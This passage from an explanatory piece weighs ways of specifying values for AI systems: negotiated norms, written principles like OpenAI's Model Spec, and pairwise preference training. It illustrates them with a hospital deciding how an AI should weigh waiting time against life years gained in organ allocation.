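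Their case is philosophical, and they offer it as a research agenda rather than a tested method. Norms can express equal treatment directly, which comparisons of single cases can't. But someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and agreement on two norms doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. If a hospital's rules require it both to respect waiting time and to avoid wasting organs, it still has to decide how much weight to give each when a patient has waited ten years but would gain only two from a transplant.

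Developers already use written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The main advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read them, object to a sentence and see whether the developer changes it. Written principles can also rule things out absolutely, which a weighted sum with finite weights can't do.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that principles are usually too vague to show which one should prevail in a given case. An earlier project that gathered principles from the public produced statements such as "The AI should be fun." In one common method of training on principles, a language model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits the principles better. This method still relies on forced choices, and the model's choices can depend on the order of the replies and can form cycles.

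The hospital can check how much its text leaves open by having the AI apply it to the pairs of patients from the survey. Suppose the AI counts a year of waiting as two life years when the text says that long waits deserve "substantial" weight, but as four when staff change the word to "considerable". Then the text doesn't specify how many life years a year of waiting is worth, and staff will have to add a number or some worked examples.
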